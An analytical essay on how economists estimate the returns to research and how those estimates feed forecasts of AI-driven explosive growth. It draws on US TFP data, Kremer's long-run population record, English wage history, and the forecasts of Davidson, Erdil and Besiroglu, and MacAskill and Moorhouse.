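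They tried anyway, but couldn't use ordinary regression because it requires the logarithm of each period's growth, which is undefined when TFP falls, as it did in the US between 1976 and 1983. Instead, they fitted a version of the idea production function in which technology drifts upward but also fluctuates at random, and research effort and the level of technology determine the size of both movements. The best fit had λ = 1.33 and β = 5.42, but the standard errors, about 0.8 and 2.5, are large enough to make the individual values nearly useless.

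Estimates of the ratio are much more stable, with a best fit of r = 0.245. To measure the uncertainty, the researchers refitted the model to 100 resampled versions of the data. Six of the fits had a negative λ, which would mean that extra research slows progress. Among the other 94, the median r was 0.25 and the standard error was 0.056. The shortcut gives a similar result for the same years: dividing TFP growth of 1.41 percent by effort growth of 5.15 percent gives r ≈ 0.27. In computer chess, however, the shortcut gave about three times the fitted value.

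The range within two standard errors of the r estimate of 0.25 is roughly 0.14 to 0.36. This range lies between the two whole-economy thresholds of 0.1 and 0.65, so statistical uncertainty about r does not change the conclusion under either threshold. The speed of any change is less certain, because it also depends on β.

Erdil and colleagues' remedy is to use outside information about λ, either by fixing its value or by starting from a probability distribution and updating it on the data. This makes the estimate tidier, but it also means that the estimate of β depends largely on what the modeller already believed about λ.

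Erdil and colleagues also tested the more basic question of whether research effort has any detectable influence on US TFP. They compared their model with one in which λ = 0, so that technology improves regardless of how many people do research. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). The resampled fits gave a p-value of about 0.06, still above the usual threshold of 0.05. They conclude that the data give only weak evidence that this measure of research drives TFP, so anyone who believes it does needs independent reasons.

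The data contain so little independent variation that even a strong effect of research would be hard to detect, so the test result is not evidence that research does not matter. There are also separate reasons to think it does, most plainly that new technologies come from people who work on them. But the result does change how to interpret the 0.32, which is the value of r only if the idea production function holds and this measure of effort is the right one. The US time series does little to check either condition.

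### What counts as research, and what counts as technology

Measured effort could plausibly have grown faster than true effort, which would make the estimate of r too low, or more slowly, which would make it too high.

The wage adjustment probably biases r downward. College degrees were much rarer in 1949 than in 2015, so graduates in 1949 were a more select group. The average graduate's earnings may therefore have grown more slowly than the pay of a researcher of constant ability, and dividing spending by those earnings would then overstate the growth of effort. Relatedly, the people drawn into research as it expands may be less productive at it than those already there. If true effort grew by 4.15 percent a year since 1948 instead of 5.15 percent, the shortcut's r would rise from 0.27 to 0.34. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that degrees have become less selective, but have no clean way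 to correct for it.

Omitting research inputs biases the estimate of r upward if those inputs grew faster than measured effort, because the progress they produced is attributed to that effort. These inputs include better instruments, cheaper computing and discoveries in neighbouring fields. Wages are an especially poor price index for computing. A dollar buys vastly more computation than it did in 1970, and dividing research spending by graduate earnings misses nearly all of that increase.

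The estimate of r also depends on how broadly the field is defined, as the crops showed. Young fields are especially sensitive to this choice, because a narrow count of specialists starts near zero and can grow many times faster than a broad count of everyone whose work might help, so the narrow count gives a lower r. Critics have argued that the results of Bloom and colleagues change under other reasonable measures of effort, above all for Moore's law. Erdil and colleagues think the weak statistical link between effort and TFP strengthens this criticism. One could in principle choose the measure of effort that best predicts progress, but they find that in practice there may be no measure that predicts it better than assuming effort has no effect.

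Errors in TFP also carry over to r. An economist who credits too little growth to schooling ends up with too much TFP growth and too high an r. Estimates of TFP growth can differ greatly. One based on official Chinese statistics puts China's TFP growth at 3.6 percent a year from 1978 to 2004, while a widely used international dataset gives a figure near zero, mainly because it is built on a higher assumed level of Chinese output in 1978. US data are less controversial, which is one reason for using them.

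Jones tries to separate new technology from better use of existing technology by writing TFP as the product of technology and a term for how well the economy allocates its resources. If better allocation explains some of the past growth, then technology grew more slowly than TFP, and r is lower than 0.32.

Asterisk's recent *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* reverses this argument and challenges the whole idea of rising difficulty. It says a growing body of evidence suggests that markets have become less effective at turning breakthrough technologies into productivity growth. If so, technology has been improving faster than TFP, and the r for technology is higher than Bloom and colleagues' method implies. Both corrections could be right for different decades, if allocation improved for much of the twentieth century and worsened later.

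The challenge matters less for forecasts of AI-driven growth than its title suggests, because discoveries by AI researchers would have to pass through the same markets before they raised output. Unless automation also fixed whatever is wrong with those markets, the lower r would still be the relevant one for predicting economic growth. The argument would matter more for forecasting the technology itself.

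### Foreign ideas, delays and opportunity

American productivity also depends on research done in other countries. If foreign research has grown faster than American research, counting only US research understates the growth of the input and overstates r. In agriculture, for example, replacing US research with world research lowers r from 0.45 to 0.30, although the periods differ slightly. The same correction for the whole economy would push r below 0.32. World research is the natural input for a global forecast, but it is harder to measure, and discoveries made abroad may take years to reach American firms.

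Delays cause errors only when the growth rate of effort changes. Suppose r is 0.25, effort has been growing by 5 percent a year, and discoveries take ten years to affect productivity. Technology then grows by 1.25 percent a year. If effort growth slows to 3 percent, technology keeps growing by 1.25 percent for another decade, and dividing its current growth rate by that of effort gives r ≈ 0.42, which is too high. If effort growth sped up instead, the estimate would be too low. Averaging over many decades reduces the problem, which favours the series from 1930 over shorter ones. Matching each year's productivity growth with effort growth from some years earlier would address the problem more directly, but the right delay is unknown.

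The last difficulty is that research effort responds to opportunity. Firms hire researchers when a field looks promising, so effort and progress rise together even if the extra researchers contribute little. This makes λ look too high. Governments sometimes put money into problems because progress has stalled, which makes λ look too low. Erdil and colleagues do not claim to know which effect is larger.

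Economists usually address this problem by looking for an instrument, which is something that affects progress only by changing research effort. An unexpected change in a research budget might qualify if it were unrelated to the state of the science. Erdil and colleagues could not find an instrument that had enough data and was clearly more believable than assuming that effort does not respond to opportunity. They consider the problem less pressing for US TFP, where they found no significant effect of effort even without the correction. Instruments also tend to add noise while removing bias, and the US series already contains very little information.

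## Estimates from long-run history

Postwar US data cannot separate λ from β, but world history contains much more variation. Population grew from about 4 million in 10,000 BC to more than 5 billion in 1990, and its yearly growth rate rose several hundredfold. No figures exist for research spending or productivity over most of this period, so economists who use the long record let population stand in for both. A larger population contains more potential inventors, and when food limits the number of people, a larger population is also a sign of better technology.

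### What population growth reveals

Suppose people devote a constant share of their effort to inventing, so that research effort R is proportional to population N. They produce output with a fixed amount of land, whose share of production is ν:

output = A · N^(1−ν)

Income per person is then A · N^(−ν). With the same technology, more people means less land for each of them, so income falls. Thomas Malthus argued that population grows when income is above subsistence and shrinks when it is below. If so, better technology raises income only until the population has grown enough to bring it back down. For income to stay constant, A has to rise in proportion to N^ν, which means that

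growth of A = ν × growth of N

Replacing R with N and A with N^ν in the idea production function gives

growth of N = constant × N^(λ − βν)

If the exponent λ − βν equals 1, doubling the population doubles its growth rate. If the exponent is zero, population grows at a steady rate, and if it is negative, growth slows. Since λ − βν equals β(r − ν), growth accelerates only when r exceeds ν, the same condition as in a fully automated economy.

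Population data can therefore be used to estimate λ − βν, but not r. The table shows several pairs of λ and β that give an exponent of 1 when land's share is one third.

| β | λ | r |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | infinite |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 3.1 | 2.0 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 0.43 |

Every row implies the same population history. Any r above one third could fit with the right β. If the assumptions hold, accelerating population growth shows that r exceeds land's share of production, but not by how much.

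### A million years of population data

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, tested the prediction on 37 intervals between one million BC and 1990. His population figures come from archaeological evidence for the earliest periods, from sources such as Roman and Chinese censuses after 200 BC, and mostly from the United Nations after 1920. In a simple regression, population growth is about half a percentage point faster for each additional billion people. The fitted line passes close to the origin, as it should if the growth rate is proportional to population.

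Kremer then estimated the exponent itself and got values from 0.91 to 1.43. The result depends on whether he gives longer intervals more weight and whether he includes the years after 1960, when rising incomes had begun to hold down births. He advises taking these numbers "with a grain of salt", because a wide range of exponents fits the data almost equally well.

An exponent near 1 implies a surprisingly high λ. Kremer rules out a negative β because technological progress would then accelerate ever faster even with a constant population, which modern growth rates do not show. If β is zero or above, λ must be about 1 or more, so twice as many people must make about twice as much progress or more. Duplicated work would push λ below 1, so something must offset it, perhaps the specialisation and exchange of ideas that a larger population allows.

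To separate the two parameters, Kremer assumes that in the richest modern economies technology grows by 2 percent a year and population by 1 percent, which gives r = 2. With a land share of one third and an exponent of 1, the solution is λ = 1.2 and β = 0.6.

This r is about six times the 0.32 that Bloom and colleagues' data imply for the US economy, mainly because Kremer measures research effort differently. He divides technology growth by population growth of 1 percent, whereas the research effort that Bloom and colleagues measure grew by 4.3 percent a year. Dividing Kremer's 2 percent by 4.3 percent would give an r of 0.47. An r per person differs from an r per unit of research spending whenever the share of people doing research changes.

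Kremer's other test compares technology in five regions that were isolated from one another, so it does not depend on ancient growth rates. When the ice caps melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. If these regions started with similar technology and equally dense populations, the larger ones had more people and should have advanced faster. By 1500 their technology ranked in exactly the order of their land area, which had a 1 in 120 probability of happening by chance. The Old World led, followed by the Americas, which had cities and calendars, and then by mainland Australia, whose people were hunter-gatherers. Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and the people of Flinders Island had died out.

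The ranking is good evidence that λ is above zero, because it is hard to explain if the number of people has no effect on invention. It is much weaker evidence about the size of λ, or about β. The initial populations are also inferred from land area, which is a crude guide given that more than half of Australia is desert. Kremer used a version of the model with λ = 1 and β = 0 to predict population densities in 1500. It did well for Australia and Tasmania, but it predicted about 0.06 people per square kilometre in the Americas, where the estimated density was 0.36.

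### Modern returns in an ancient economy

Bloom and colleagues estimate λ = 1 and β = 3.1 for the modern US economy. The last column below shows how much population growth should have sped up between 10,000 BC and 1700 according to the same equation with these values. Population rose about 150-fold over that period.

| Land's share (ν) | Exponent (λ − βν) | Predicted change in population growth |
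|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.69 | rises about 32-fold |
| 0.2 | 0.38 | rises about 7-fold |
| 1/3 | −0.03 | falls by about 15 percent |

In Kremer's data, growth rose about 74-fold, from 0.0045 percent a year after 10,000 BC to 0.33 percent after 1700. None of the three land shares produces an increase near that size, and with a share of one third, the modern estimates imply no acceleration.

Changing λ cannot change that last result if r stays at 0.32, because the sign of the exponent depends only on whether r exceeds the land share ν, and 0.32 is just below one third. The older values that Besiroglu and colleagues surveyed, λ = 0.4 and β = 0.5, imply acceleration at this land share, but the resulting exponent is only 0.23, enough for growth to triple.

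Land's share therefore matters a great deal, but nobody measured it for most of history. Kremer calls one third a "generous" estimate, because landlords usually took less than half of a sharecropper's harvest and even very poor economies produced clothes and houses as well as food. He also considers a share of 0.1, which would make the modern estimates fit much better. Even then, with λ = 1 the exponent cannot exceed 1 unless β is negative, so it cannot match the upper part of Kremer's range.

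Keeping both the modern β and Kremer's exponent requires changing another assumption. λ could be about 2, as in the first table. β might also have been lower in the past, if improvements were easier to find when technology was primitive. Or the share of effort that people devoted to inventing could have risen. At a land share of one third, the inventing share would have had to roughly double with every doubling of the population.

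These changes affect a forecast differently. If λ is 2, the forecast should also use 2. If inventors became a larger share of the population, the modern r can stay the same, but the ancient acceleration was partly due to something other than the feedback between population and ideas. A forecaster who takes r = 0.32 from modern data and cites ancient acceleration as support for the same model needs to say which change they are making.

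### A rising share of inventors

Hardly anyone did research for a living before 1800. Farmers who selected better seed and smiths who improved ploughs spent part of their time inventing, but no census recorded how much. Kremer assumes that each person's output of ideas stayed constant on average. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999) instead lets the share of people working on new ideas change over time and infers it from population growth.

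Jones's model begins in 25,000 BC and contains births, deaths and a fixed amount of land. A variable he calls property rights sets both the share of output that pays inventors and the share of workers who become inventors. For each interval in Kremer's population data, Jones finds the share of inventors that makes the simulated population match the recorded one. If the recorded population grew more slowly than the model predicts even with no inventors, he adds a temporary fall in productivity, which war or famine could cause.

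The returns to research are inputs to this exercise. Jones sets λ at 0.75, which he considers reasonable given estimates of the social return to research, and takes a land share of one third from Kremer. He then tries four values of φ. He finds the highest implausible because it implies that people around 5000 BC spent as much as 5 percent of output on invention, a level not seen again until the twentieth century. He settles on φ = 0.5, so β is 0.5 and r is 1.5.

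These values give an exponent of 0.75 − 0.5/3 ≈ 0.58. Population growth accelerates on its own, and the model produces an industrial revolution even when the share of inventors stays constant. But the acceleration is weaker than Kremer's exponents imply, so changes in the share of inventors must account for the rest.

In the fitted model, the number of new ideas per year rises about 110,000-fold between 25,000 BC and the twentieth century. The larger population contributes a factor of 108, earlier discoveries a factor of 4, and the rising share of inventors a factor of 245. If the share had stayed at its nineteenth-century level, the Industrial Revolution would have come more than 300 years later.

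Jones assumes the twentieth-century share of 5 percent and calculates the earlier shares as whatever the rest of the model needs to fit the population figures. The earlier shares therefore also reflect every other influence on growth and every error in the data, so the factor of 245 is not a measurement of property rights. The solution contains no new ideas between 500 BC and AD 600, even though Euclid and most of Roman engineering date from that period.

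Jones also shows that fitting a model to history does little to narrow the range of plausible values for β. He reports that most of his results barely change with φ, but the predictions about the future change a lot. Predicted world population levels off at slightly more than 25 billion with φ = 0.5, but passes 250 billion with φ = 0.

### Evidence from Britain

English records allow direct estimates of productivity over several centuries. In *When Did Growth Begin?*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025) use the wages of unskilled building workers and population size from 1250 to 1870. If technology doesn't change, wages should fall as population grows, because each worker has less land. If wages and population rise together, productivity has probably improved.

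Bouscasse and colleagues estimate how strongly wages respond to population by comparing the 1340s with the 1360s, because the Black Death of 1348 killed a large part of the population for reasons unrelated to the economy. Each 1 percent fall in population raised wages by about 0.7 percent. By 1630 both wages and population had returned almost exactly to their 1300 levels, which suggests that technology improved little, if at all, between those dates.

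In the full model in *When Did Growth Begin?*, productivity growth was zero until about 1600, 2 percent per decade from 1600 to 1800, and 5 percent per decade from 1810 to 1860. The last figure depends on how the model treats land. A simpler version, in which land stays as important as before, gives 19 percent per decade after 1810. The full model also includes capital and lets land's share fall after 1760, as steam power replaced energy that people had obtained from the land, so it attributes much of the faster output growth to these changes instead of to productivity. An earlier draft of the paper had somewhat higher growth rates, 3 percent per decade from 1600 and 6 percent from 1770.

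The response to the Black Death suggests a larger land share than Kremer's one-third. Bouscasse and colleagues calculate a share of 0.46, using an outside estimate of how easily farmers can substitute labour for land. With that share, the modern λ and β would give an exponent of 1 − 3.1 × 0.46 ≈ −0.43. If population responded to wages instead of average income, technology had to rise by 0.7 percent for each 1 percent rise in population, and the exponent falls to about −1.2. On this evidence, the modern estimates fit preindustrial England worse than they appear to under Kremer's assumption.

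An estimate of zero productivity growth in England before 1600 does not refute Kremer's model. World population grew by about 0.6 percent per decade between 1200 and 1500. Multiplying that rate by 0.7 gives productivity growth of about 0.4 percent per decade, which is too slow to distinguish from zero in the English data.

The English results are a bigger problem for the assumption that income stays near subsistence. After a plague, the population took more than a century to recover half of its loss. Wages could therefore stay well above their long-run level for centuries, and the pull back towards that level became even weaker after 1760. A delay of this length hardly matters over ten thousand years, but it matters a great deal between 1600 and 1850, when much of the acceleration took place.

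Madsen, Ang and Banerjee (2010), in *Four Centuries of British Economic Growth*, measure research directly by counting patent applications by British residents between 1620 and 2006, instead of using population. They compare two theories. Under the semi-endogenous theory, patenting and productivity should keep a stable long-run relationship, while under the rival Schumpeterian theory, in which product variety grows, patents per worker should be stable. They also test which measure of research better explains growth over five-year periods, in tests that include trade barriers, investment, foreign knowledge and other influences.

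They conclude that innovation was an important force in the Industrial Revolution and that the British record fits the Schumpeterian theory. If that theory also held in earlier times, a larger population would not speed up technology, because the extra inventors would spread out over more products. Kremer's feedback loop would then stop working.

One country is a poor test of that loop, however. Kremer points out that Belgium is rich because it can use technology from everywhere, not because Belgians invented most of it. British productivity likewise depended on inventors outside Britain as well as those within it. Madsen and colleagues include foreign knowledge in their growth regressions, but when they compare patents with the labour force, they use British figures for both.

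The measure of land's share is also questionable, because it is agriculture's share of total output, which includes the wages of farm workers. If farming produced three quarters of output and landowners received half of that, land's share would be 0.375, not 0.75. Using the larger figure exaggerates how much population growth held back income in the earlier centuries.

### How reliable are the ancient figures?

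Estimates of ancient population can differ more than tenfold. Kremer's main series has 7 million people in 4000 BC, while an older series that he reproduces has 86.5 million. In the older series, population growth slowed from 0.07 to 0.01 percent a year over the next four thousand years.

Kremer argues that random errors would bias the data against his finding. If a historian underestimates the population at one date, growth to the next date looks too fast, so a low population appears to go with high growth. The absolute errors in the earliest growth rates are also small, because growth was close to zero. He finds a positive relationship between population and growth in all three alternative series he tries. These arguments support the existence of acceleration more than they support the estimated exponent. Growth rates from the past two centuries are by far the highest in the data and strongly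 influence the unweighted estimates, even though incomes had by then risen far above subsistence.

Several of the best-known studies also share data. Jones takes his population figures from Kremer, and DeLong (1998) uses Kremer's figures for much of his series on world output. Hanson (2000) uses DeLong's output series. According to Hanson, DeLong filled a gap in the income data with a relationship between income and population growth observed between about 1850 and 1950. Because part of the output series assumes a link between income and population, it is a weak test of theories that contain such a link.

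Fitting a curve to world output instead of population does not solve the identification problem. While income stays near subsistence, output is proportional to population, so the curve's exponent is again λ − βν. After 1800 output also grew because people became richer, so a single exponent for the whole record mixes the two periods. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, models world output over many millennia and asks whether the agricultural and industrial revolutions were one-off events or part of a process that is still under way. A simple power law fits his data back to 10,000 BC, and Davidson (2021) notes in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that extending it makes output infinite by 2047. Engineers who fitted a similar curve to population in 1960 gave the date as Friday, 13 November 2026, presumably in jest.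 Their curve did not account for people having fewer children as they became richer.

The rival explanation is that growth sped up in a few distinct steps. Hanson describes history as a sequence of periods with roughly constant growth rates. Davidson gives the feedback between ideas and population an important role, but acknowledges that most papers on long-run growth emphasise a single structural change around the Industrial Revolution. In one such model, by the economists Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott, technology eventually improves enough for firms to switch to production that needs much less land.

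A switch of this kind lowers ν, so it can reconcile the modern r with at least part of the historical record. With r = 0.32, population growth would not accelerate while land's share was 0.46, but it would once the share fell below 0.32. The fall in land's share could then explain the slow growth before 1600 and the faster growth afterwards without any change in the returns to research. This growth pattern would also provide no evidence that r exceeded land's share in earlier times, so it would no longer set a lower bound on r.

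Statistical tests do not settle which explanation is right. Kremer finds no break at 1800 in his full sample, but he can find one if the data end in 1960. The English estimates do not settle it either, because Bouscasse and colleagues allow productivity growth to change only twice, once before 1810 and once in 1810, so a smooth acceleration would also show up as two steps. In their simpler version, growth rises slowly after 1600, from 3.2 percent per decade before 1640 to 4.5 percent between 1680 and 1810, which looks more gradual than a single jump.

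The middle of Kremer's series fits poorly with an exponent near 1. Population grew by an average of 0.07 percent a year between 4000 and 1000 BC, 0.12 percent over the next thousand years, and 0.06 percent between AD 1 and 1500. Growth was no faster at the end than at the beginning, even though the population rose from 7 million to 425 million. Kremer's longer averages show a rise, from 0.037 percent between 10,000 BC and AD 1 to 0.073 percent between AD 1 and 1600, but the first average includes several thousand years of very slow growth before 4000 BC.

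Wars and plagues explain some of the flatness. Between 1000 and 1200, before the Mongol conquests in China and the Black Death, growth averaged 0.15 percent a year. That was a little more than twice the rate between 4000 and 1000 BC, when the population was about a sixteenth as large, so the implied exponent is roughly 0.3. The modern estimates give 0.38 if land's share was 0.2, which is much closer to this exponent than to the one for the whole period from 10,000 BC to 1700.

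## How whole-economy forecasts chose their values

The estimates so far could support an r of 0.25, 0.8 or 1.5. Davidson starts from about 0.32, the value that Bloom and colleagues' data imply for the US economy, and so do Erdil and Besiroglu. But in 2021 Davidson put the probability of explosive growth by 2100 at about 30 percent, while Erdil and Besiroglu later put it at about even. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), consider it likely that AI will compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. Their argument depends mostly on how fast research effort will grow, and r determines only how much progress that effort produces.

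### Davidson's conservative value

Davidson takes λ = 1 and φ = −2.1, which gives β = 3.1. He considers this conservative, because other estimates imply that research gets harder more slowly. A pessimistic value suits his question, which is whether economics gives a good reason to dismiss explosive growth this century. A model that produces explosive growth even when ideas are getting much harder to find is better evidence on that question than one that needs high returns to research.

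He often rounds β to 3, but he uses 4 in Roodman's model, where a share of output goes into research. A research budget measured in output grows faster than the number of researchers it can hire, because researchers' pay rises too, so the same progress implies a larger β, and r falls to 0.25. His conclusions don't depend on which value he uses.

Davidson also had to choose the equation. In the models where constant research produces constant growth, β must be exactly zero. Growth fades towards zero if β is slightly higher and explodes if it is slightly lower. Each discovery uses up an easy idea but also gives later researchers a new tool, and Davidson sees no reason for these effects to cancel out exactly. The later models in which the number of products grows need a further coincidence, because that number has to rise exactly in line with population. The semi-endogenous model only needs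 the number of researchers to grow roughly exponentially, as it did in the twentieth century. Davidson thinks there is about a 75 percent chance that this kind of model explains the recent period of steady growth.

Davidson examined the model in Pietro Peretto's *Robust Endogenous Growth* (2020), which is supposed to produce steady growth without any such coincidence. New firms enter when it is profitable and spread research more thinly, which offsets the increasing returns to research. Davidson suspected that the model still relied on a coincidence, because it makes a firm's fixed costs exactly proportional to its level of technology. Peretto confirmed to him that the model would not produce exponential growth if fixed costs rose with technology to the power of 0.9. Davidson allows that this assumption may be easier to defend than the others, since fixed costs might otherwise shrink to nothing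 or take up all of a firm's spending.

Without advanced AI, the semi-endogenous equation points towards stagnation, because the United Nations expects population growth to slow sharply this century. Davidson cites a 2017 projection by Kruse-Andersen in which income per person grows by an average of only 0.45 percent a year to 2100, even without accounting for slower population growth. So the same low r makes a slowdown likely if people do the research, but is still high enough for explosive growth if machines do everything.

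### Why growth stopped accelerating

Davidson argues that falling birth rates ended the feedback loop between ideas and population after about 1880, and that AI workers would restore it. The claim about birth rates is the most contestable part, since growth might instead have stopped accelerating because research got harder. Jones's work on ten thousand years of history gives a β of 0.5 and modern US data give about 3, which seems to fit that explanation. Davidson checks whether a change of that size could have ended the acceleration. In the models he examines, growth accelerates when population responds to output and is steady when population grows independently of output, at both values of β. He concludes that the fall in birth rates was the key factor.

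Whether growth accelerates with an accumulable population depends on land's share of production. At β = 3.1, growth accelerates only if that share is below about a third, which Davidson calls plausible. The share may have been a third or more in the preindustrial economy, but Davidson is asking what would have happened in the twentieth century if people had kept having large families, and land mattered much less by then. With a land share of 0.1, growth accelerates in Roodman's model for any β below 10.

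If population grows at its own pace, Jones's model gives steady growth for any β above zero, because only people do research. In Roodman's model, output pays for research directly, so growth can accelerate without extra people if r is above a threshold, which is 0.6 when the capital share is 0.4. The modern US value of r, 0.25, is well below this, but Roodman's own fit to data from 10,000 BC onwards gives β = 0.8, so r = 1.25. With returns that high, growth would have kept accelerating after birth rates fell.

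Davidson replies that 120 years without acceleration in the leading economies is strong evidence against such a high value today. When he fits the model only to data since AD 1000, β rises to 2.3 and r drops to about 0.43. He also suspects that estimates from the longer series count one-off gains, such as better institutions for innovation, as returns to research.

If r fell from 1.25 to below 0.6, however, harder research was a necessary part of why growth stopped accelerating. Davidson concedes that this could be true and thinks it reasonable to be uncertain about the cause, but he points out that returns might become less steep again. A better reply, based on his models, is that the condition for AI-driven growth uses today's r, which already reflects the increased difficulty of research, and 0.25 is still well above a fixed share of 0.1. The rival explanation weakens the historical precedent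 more than the forecast, because past acceleration would have happened under better returns than AI researchers will face.

The precedent would also be weaker if the Industrial Revolution was a one-off change in methods of production. Davidson replies that anyone who explains history by sudden steps needs a reason to rule out another.

### How much AI has to automate

Davidson next lets machines replace workers in growth models designed for the modern economy. The table converts several of his conditions into the r each one requires and compares that r with 1/3, the rounded value he uses for these cases.

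| What machines can do | Required r | Outcome at r = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% of production and 40% of research | above 1.5 | no acceleration |
| 75% of production and 75% of research | above 0.33 | borderline |
| All research, but people remain essential to production | above 1 | no acceleration |
| Everything, with a fixed-input share of 0.1 in production and research | above 0.11 | growth accelerates |

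The 40 percent row uses capital's recent share of US income. At that share, growth would accelerate only if r were more than four times its estimated value. Davidson thinks capital's share is unlikely to pass 75 percent within 20 years on current trends, but could pass it by the end of the century. He gives this tipping point limited weight because it disappears in more general models in which machines can be better or worse substitutes for people.

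The low economy-wide r matters most when AI does all the research but production still needs people. Aghion and colleagues use this case to argue that automated research might not raise growth, because good ideas run out faster than machines can search for them. Davidson accepts that this could happen but still expects full automation of research to cause explosive growth.

One of Davidson's reasons is that research effort would surge during the automation, which would lift growth at least temporarily. He finds it more persuasive that AI researchers would work out how to automate production, which would move the economy to the last row of the table. This treats automation as a research problem, which it is for many jobs, but research would not help with work that people want other people to do. Davidson doubts that such preferences could hold growth back by themselves, because a single group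 without them could grow explosively and eventually dominate world output.

He also argues that some fields can have much higher returns even when the average r is low. He cites estimates of φ = 0.8 for computer hardware and 0.85 for machine-learning software, which correspond to β = 0.2 and 0.15. Progress in these fields could multiply the number of AI workers even if research in most other fields were getting much harder. But a forecast that relies on this argument needs values of r for chips and software, because the US average of 0.32 no longer supports the forecast.

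Some of Davidson's models do not use r at all. In one of them, machines get better at a steady rate for reasons outside the model. Write α for the share of production that machines do. With a constant human workforce, output then grows at

α/(1 − α) × (growth rate of machine productivity)

If machines improve by 2 percent a year, output grows by about 1.3 percent a year when α = 0.4 and by 18 percent when α = 0.9. Hanson's more detailed version assumes that computers double in productivity every two years. Once they can do all human work, growth rises from 4.3 percent a year to 45 percent. Automation accounts for the increase in these models, so changing the returns to research would not change the predicted growth.

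### Where the 30 percent comes from

Davidson's 30 percent is a judgement from 2021, built from several smaller judgements. He gave a 45 percent probability to someone developing a "virtual worker" by 2080, meaning AI that can do any job that a top human worker could do remotely. He chose 2080 because growth might take a couple of decades to reach 30 percent a year. If such AI arrived, he put 80 percent on it having a strong tendency to drive explosive growth and 25 percent on an unforeseen bottleneck getting in the way. Together these give

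0.45 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.27

He gave explosive growth from some other cause a 2 percent chance if AI fell short. Including that possibility brings the total to about 28 percent, which he rounded up.

The returns to research affect only the 80 percent figure, and only loosely. He put 80 percent weight on theories in which ideas drive growth, and these predict an explosion at realistic values of β. He raised the figure to 90 percent because several other theories agree, then cut it back to 80 percent because they may all fail in an economy where machines can replace everyone. He never assigned probabilities to different values of r.

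In his own summary, Davidson gives a more guarded "at least 10%", which he gets by multiplying a probability of more than 30 percent that human-level AI arrives in time by a probability of more than a third that explosive growth follows. He also wrote that on a different day his overall probability of 30 percent might have been as low as 15 percent or as high as 60. Erdil and Besiroglu describe that 30 percent as conditional on advanced AI, but his conditional probability was about 60 percent.

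Davidson compared these judgements with a forecast that uses no theory of research. In the historical data, the growth rate rose by about 40 percent on average each time world output doubled. His model picks at random from these past changes, with more weight on recent ones, and applies them to today's growth rate. Its median date for explosive growth is 2093, with a 10 percent chance by 2036 and a 15 percent chance that it never happens. Roodman's model gives a median of 2043, partly because it predicts growth of about 7 percent a year around 2020, when actual growth was closer to 3 percent.

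The experts in a 2018 survey by Christensen and colleagues were far more sceptical. None gave even a 10 percent chance that growth in world income per person would average more than 6 percent a year to 2100. Davidson calls this the most compelling evidence against explosive growth from conventional forecasting. He also notes that the organisers showed participants growth data only for the twentieth century, and that participants rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10.

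The 45 percent for a virtual worker is the most dated part of the forecast. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a median forecast on the prediction platform Metaculus, made in February 2025, that the first general AI system would arrive in mid-2030. Metaculus's question list for July 2026 gave a later median of October 2032, still decades before 2080. Raising Davidson's 45 percent to 90 percent would lift his overall figure to about 54 percent, even if his view of research stayed the same. His later work, including the 2023 takeoff framework and the 2026 paper with Halperin and others, concentrates on narrower loops.

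### Erdil and Besiroglu's even odds

Erdil and Besiroglu describe Bloom and colleagues' figures as perhaps the best estimates of how quickly ideas get harder to find, though Erdil and Besiroglu's argument does not depend on much precision. With a fixed share of 0.1, their result would hold even if the US estimate were three times too high.

They cite three historical patterns in support of the semi-endogenous model. Economic growth accelerated while technology limited the size of the population. It stopped accelerating in the mid-twentieth century, as population growth slowed in middle- and high-income countries. The fastest long-run economic growth and the fastest population growth have both been around 3 percent a year.

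These patterns are weak evidence about whether r is 0.32. If labour's share of production is 0.65, long-run output growth in this model is 1 + r/0.65 times population growth. That is 1.5 times for r = 0.32 and 2.2 times for r = 0.8, both roughly in line with the record. The early acceleration is somewhat hard to reconcile with r = 0.32, unless land's share of production was below a third or something else about research was different.

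Erdil and Besiroglu also put some weight on theories in which institutions, such as property rights and the political system, are the deeper cause of growth. If those theories are right, adding AI workers would achieve less than the model predicts. They still regard the argument as moderately strong.

Only one of their three arguments for explosive growth uses r. Another uses the model without technological progress, where output grows by more than 30 percent a year if

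cost of an AI worker < $150,000 × (saving rate)^(10/7)

Doubling the saving rate from 20 to 40 percent raises this limit from about $15,000 to about $40,000. Delays of a few years between investing the money and having the AI workers reduce the predicted growth only slightly. The remaining argument is that rapid automation could cause a large one-off jump in output, even if research had stopped. Someone who rejected the 0.32 altogether could therefore still accept much of their case.

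They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth before 2100 at about even. They warn against high confidence because they are unsure how strictly governments will regulate AI, how soon inputs such as land and energy will run short, how fast automation will happen and how much superhuman abilities are worth. They do not list the returns to research among these uncertainties. Regulation could hold growth well below 30 percent, but they think governments would generally have to keep coordinating despite strong incentives to defect.

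Erdil and Besiroglu give even odds of explosive growth and Davidson gives 30 percent, but they could still agree about the economics. Davidson put the chance of getting sufficiently capable AI in time at 45 percent, and the chance of explosive growth given such AI at 60 percent. If Erdil and Besiroglu shared his 60 percent estimate, their even odds would imply about an 83 percent chance of getting such AI in time.

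### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse begin with the growth of research effort, which is less than 5 percent a year for humans. They estimate that the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times faster than that of humans, and they expect this to continue after AI matches human abilities. AI adds little to total research effort at first, but that changes quickly. If AI did 1 percent as much research as humans and its contribution grew 25-fold a year, it would reach a quarter of the human contribution after one year, about six times after two years and more than 150 times after three.

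Their estimate of AI's growth combines three trends. The computing power used in notable frontier training runs has grown by about 4.5 times a year since 2010. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given level of performance by about a factor of three each year. Improvements after the main training run, such as better prompting and the use of tools, contribute roughly another factor of three a year, according to an informal estimate by the AI company Anthropic. Together, these trends improve the best models' capabilities as much as a more than 30-fold yearly increase in training compute would.

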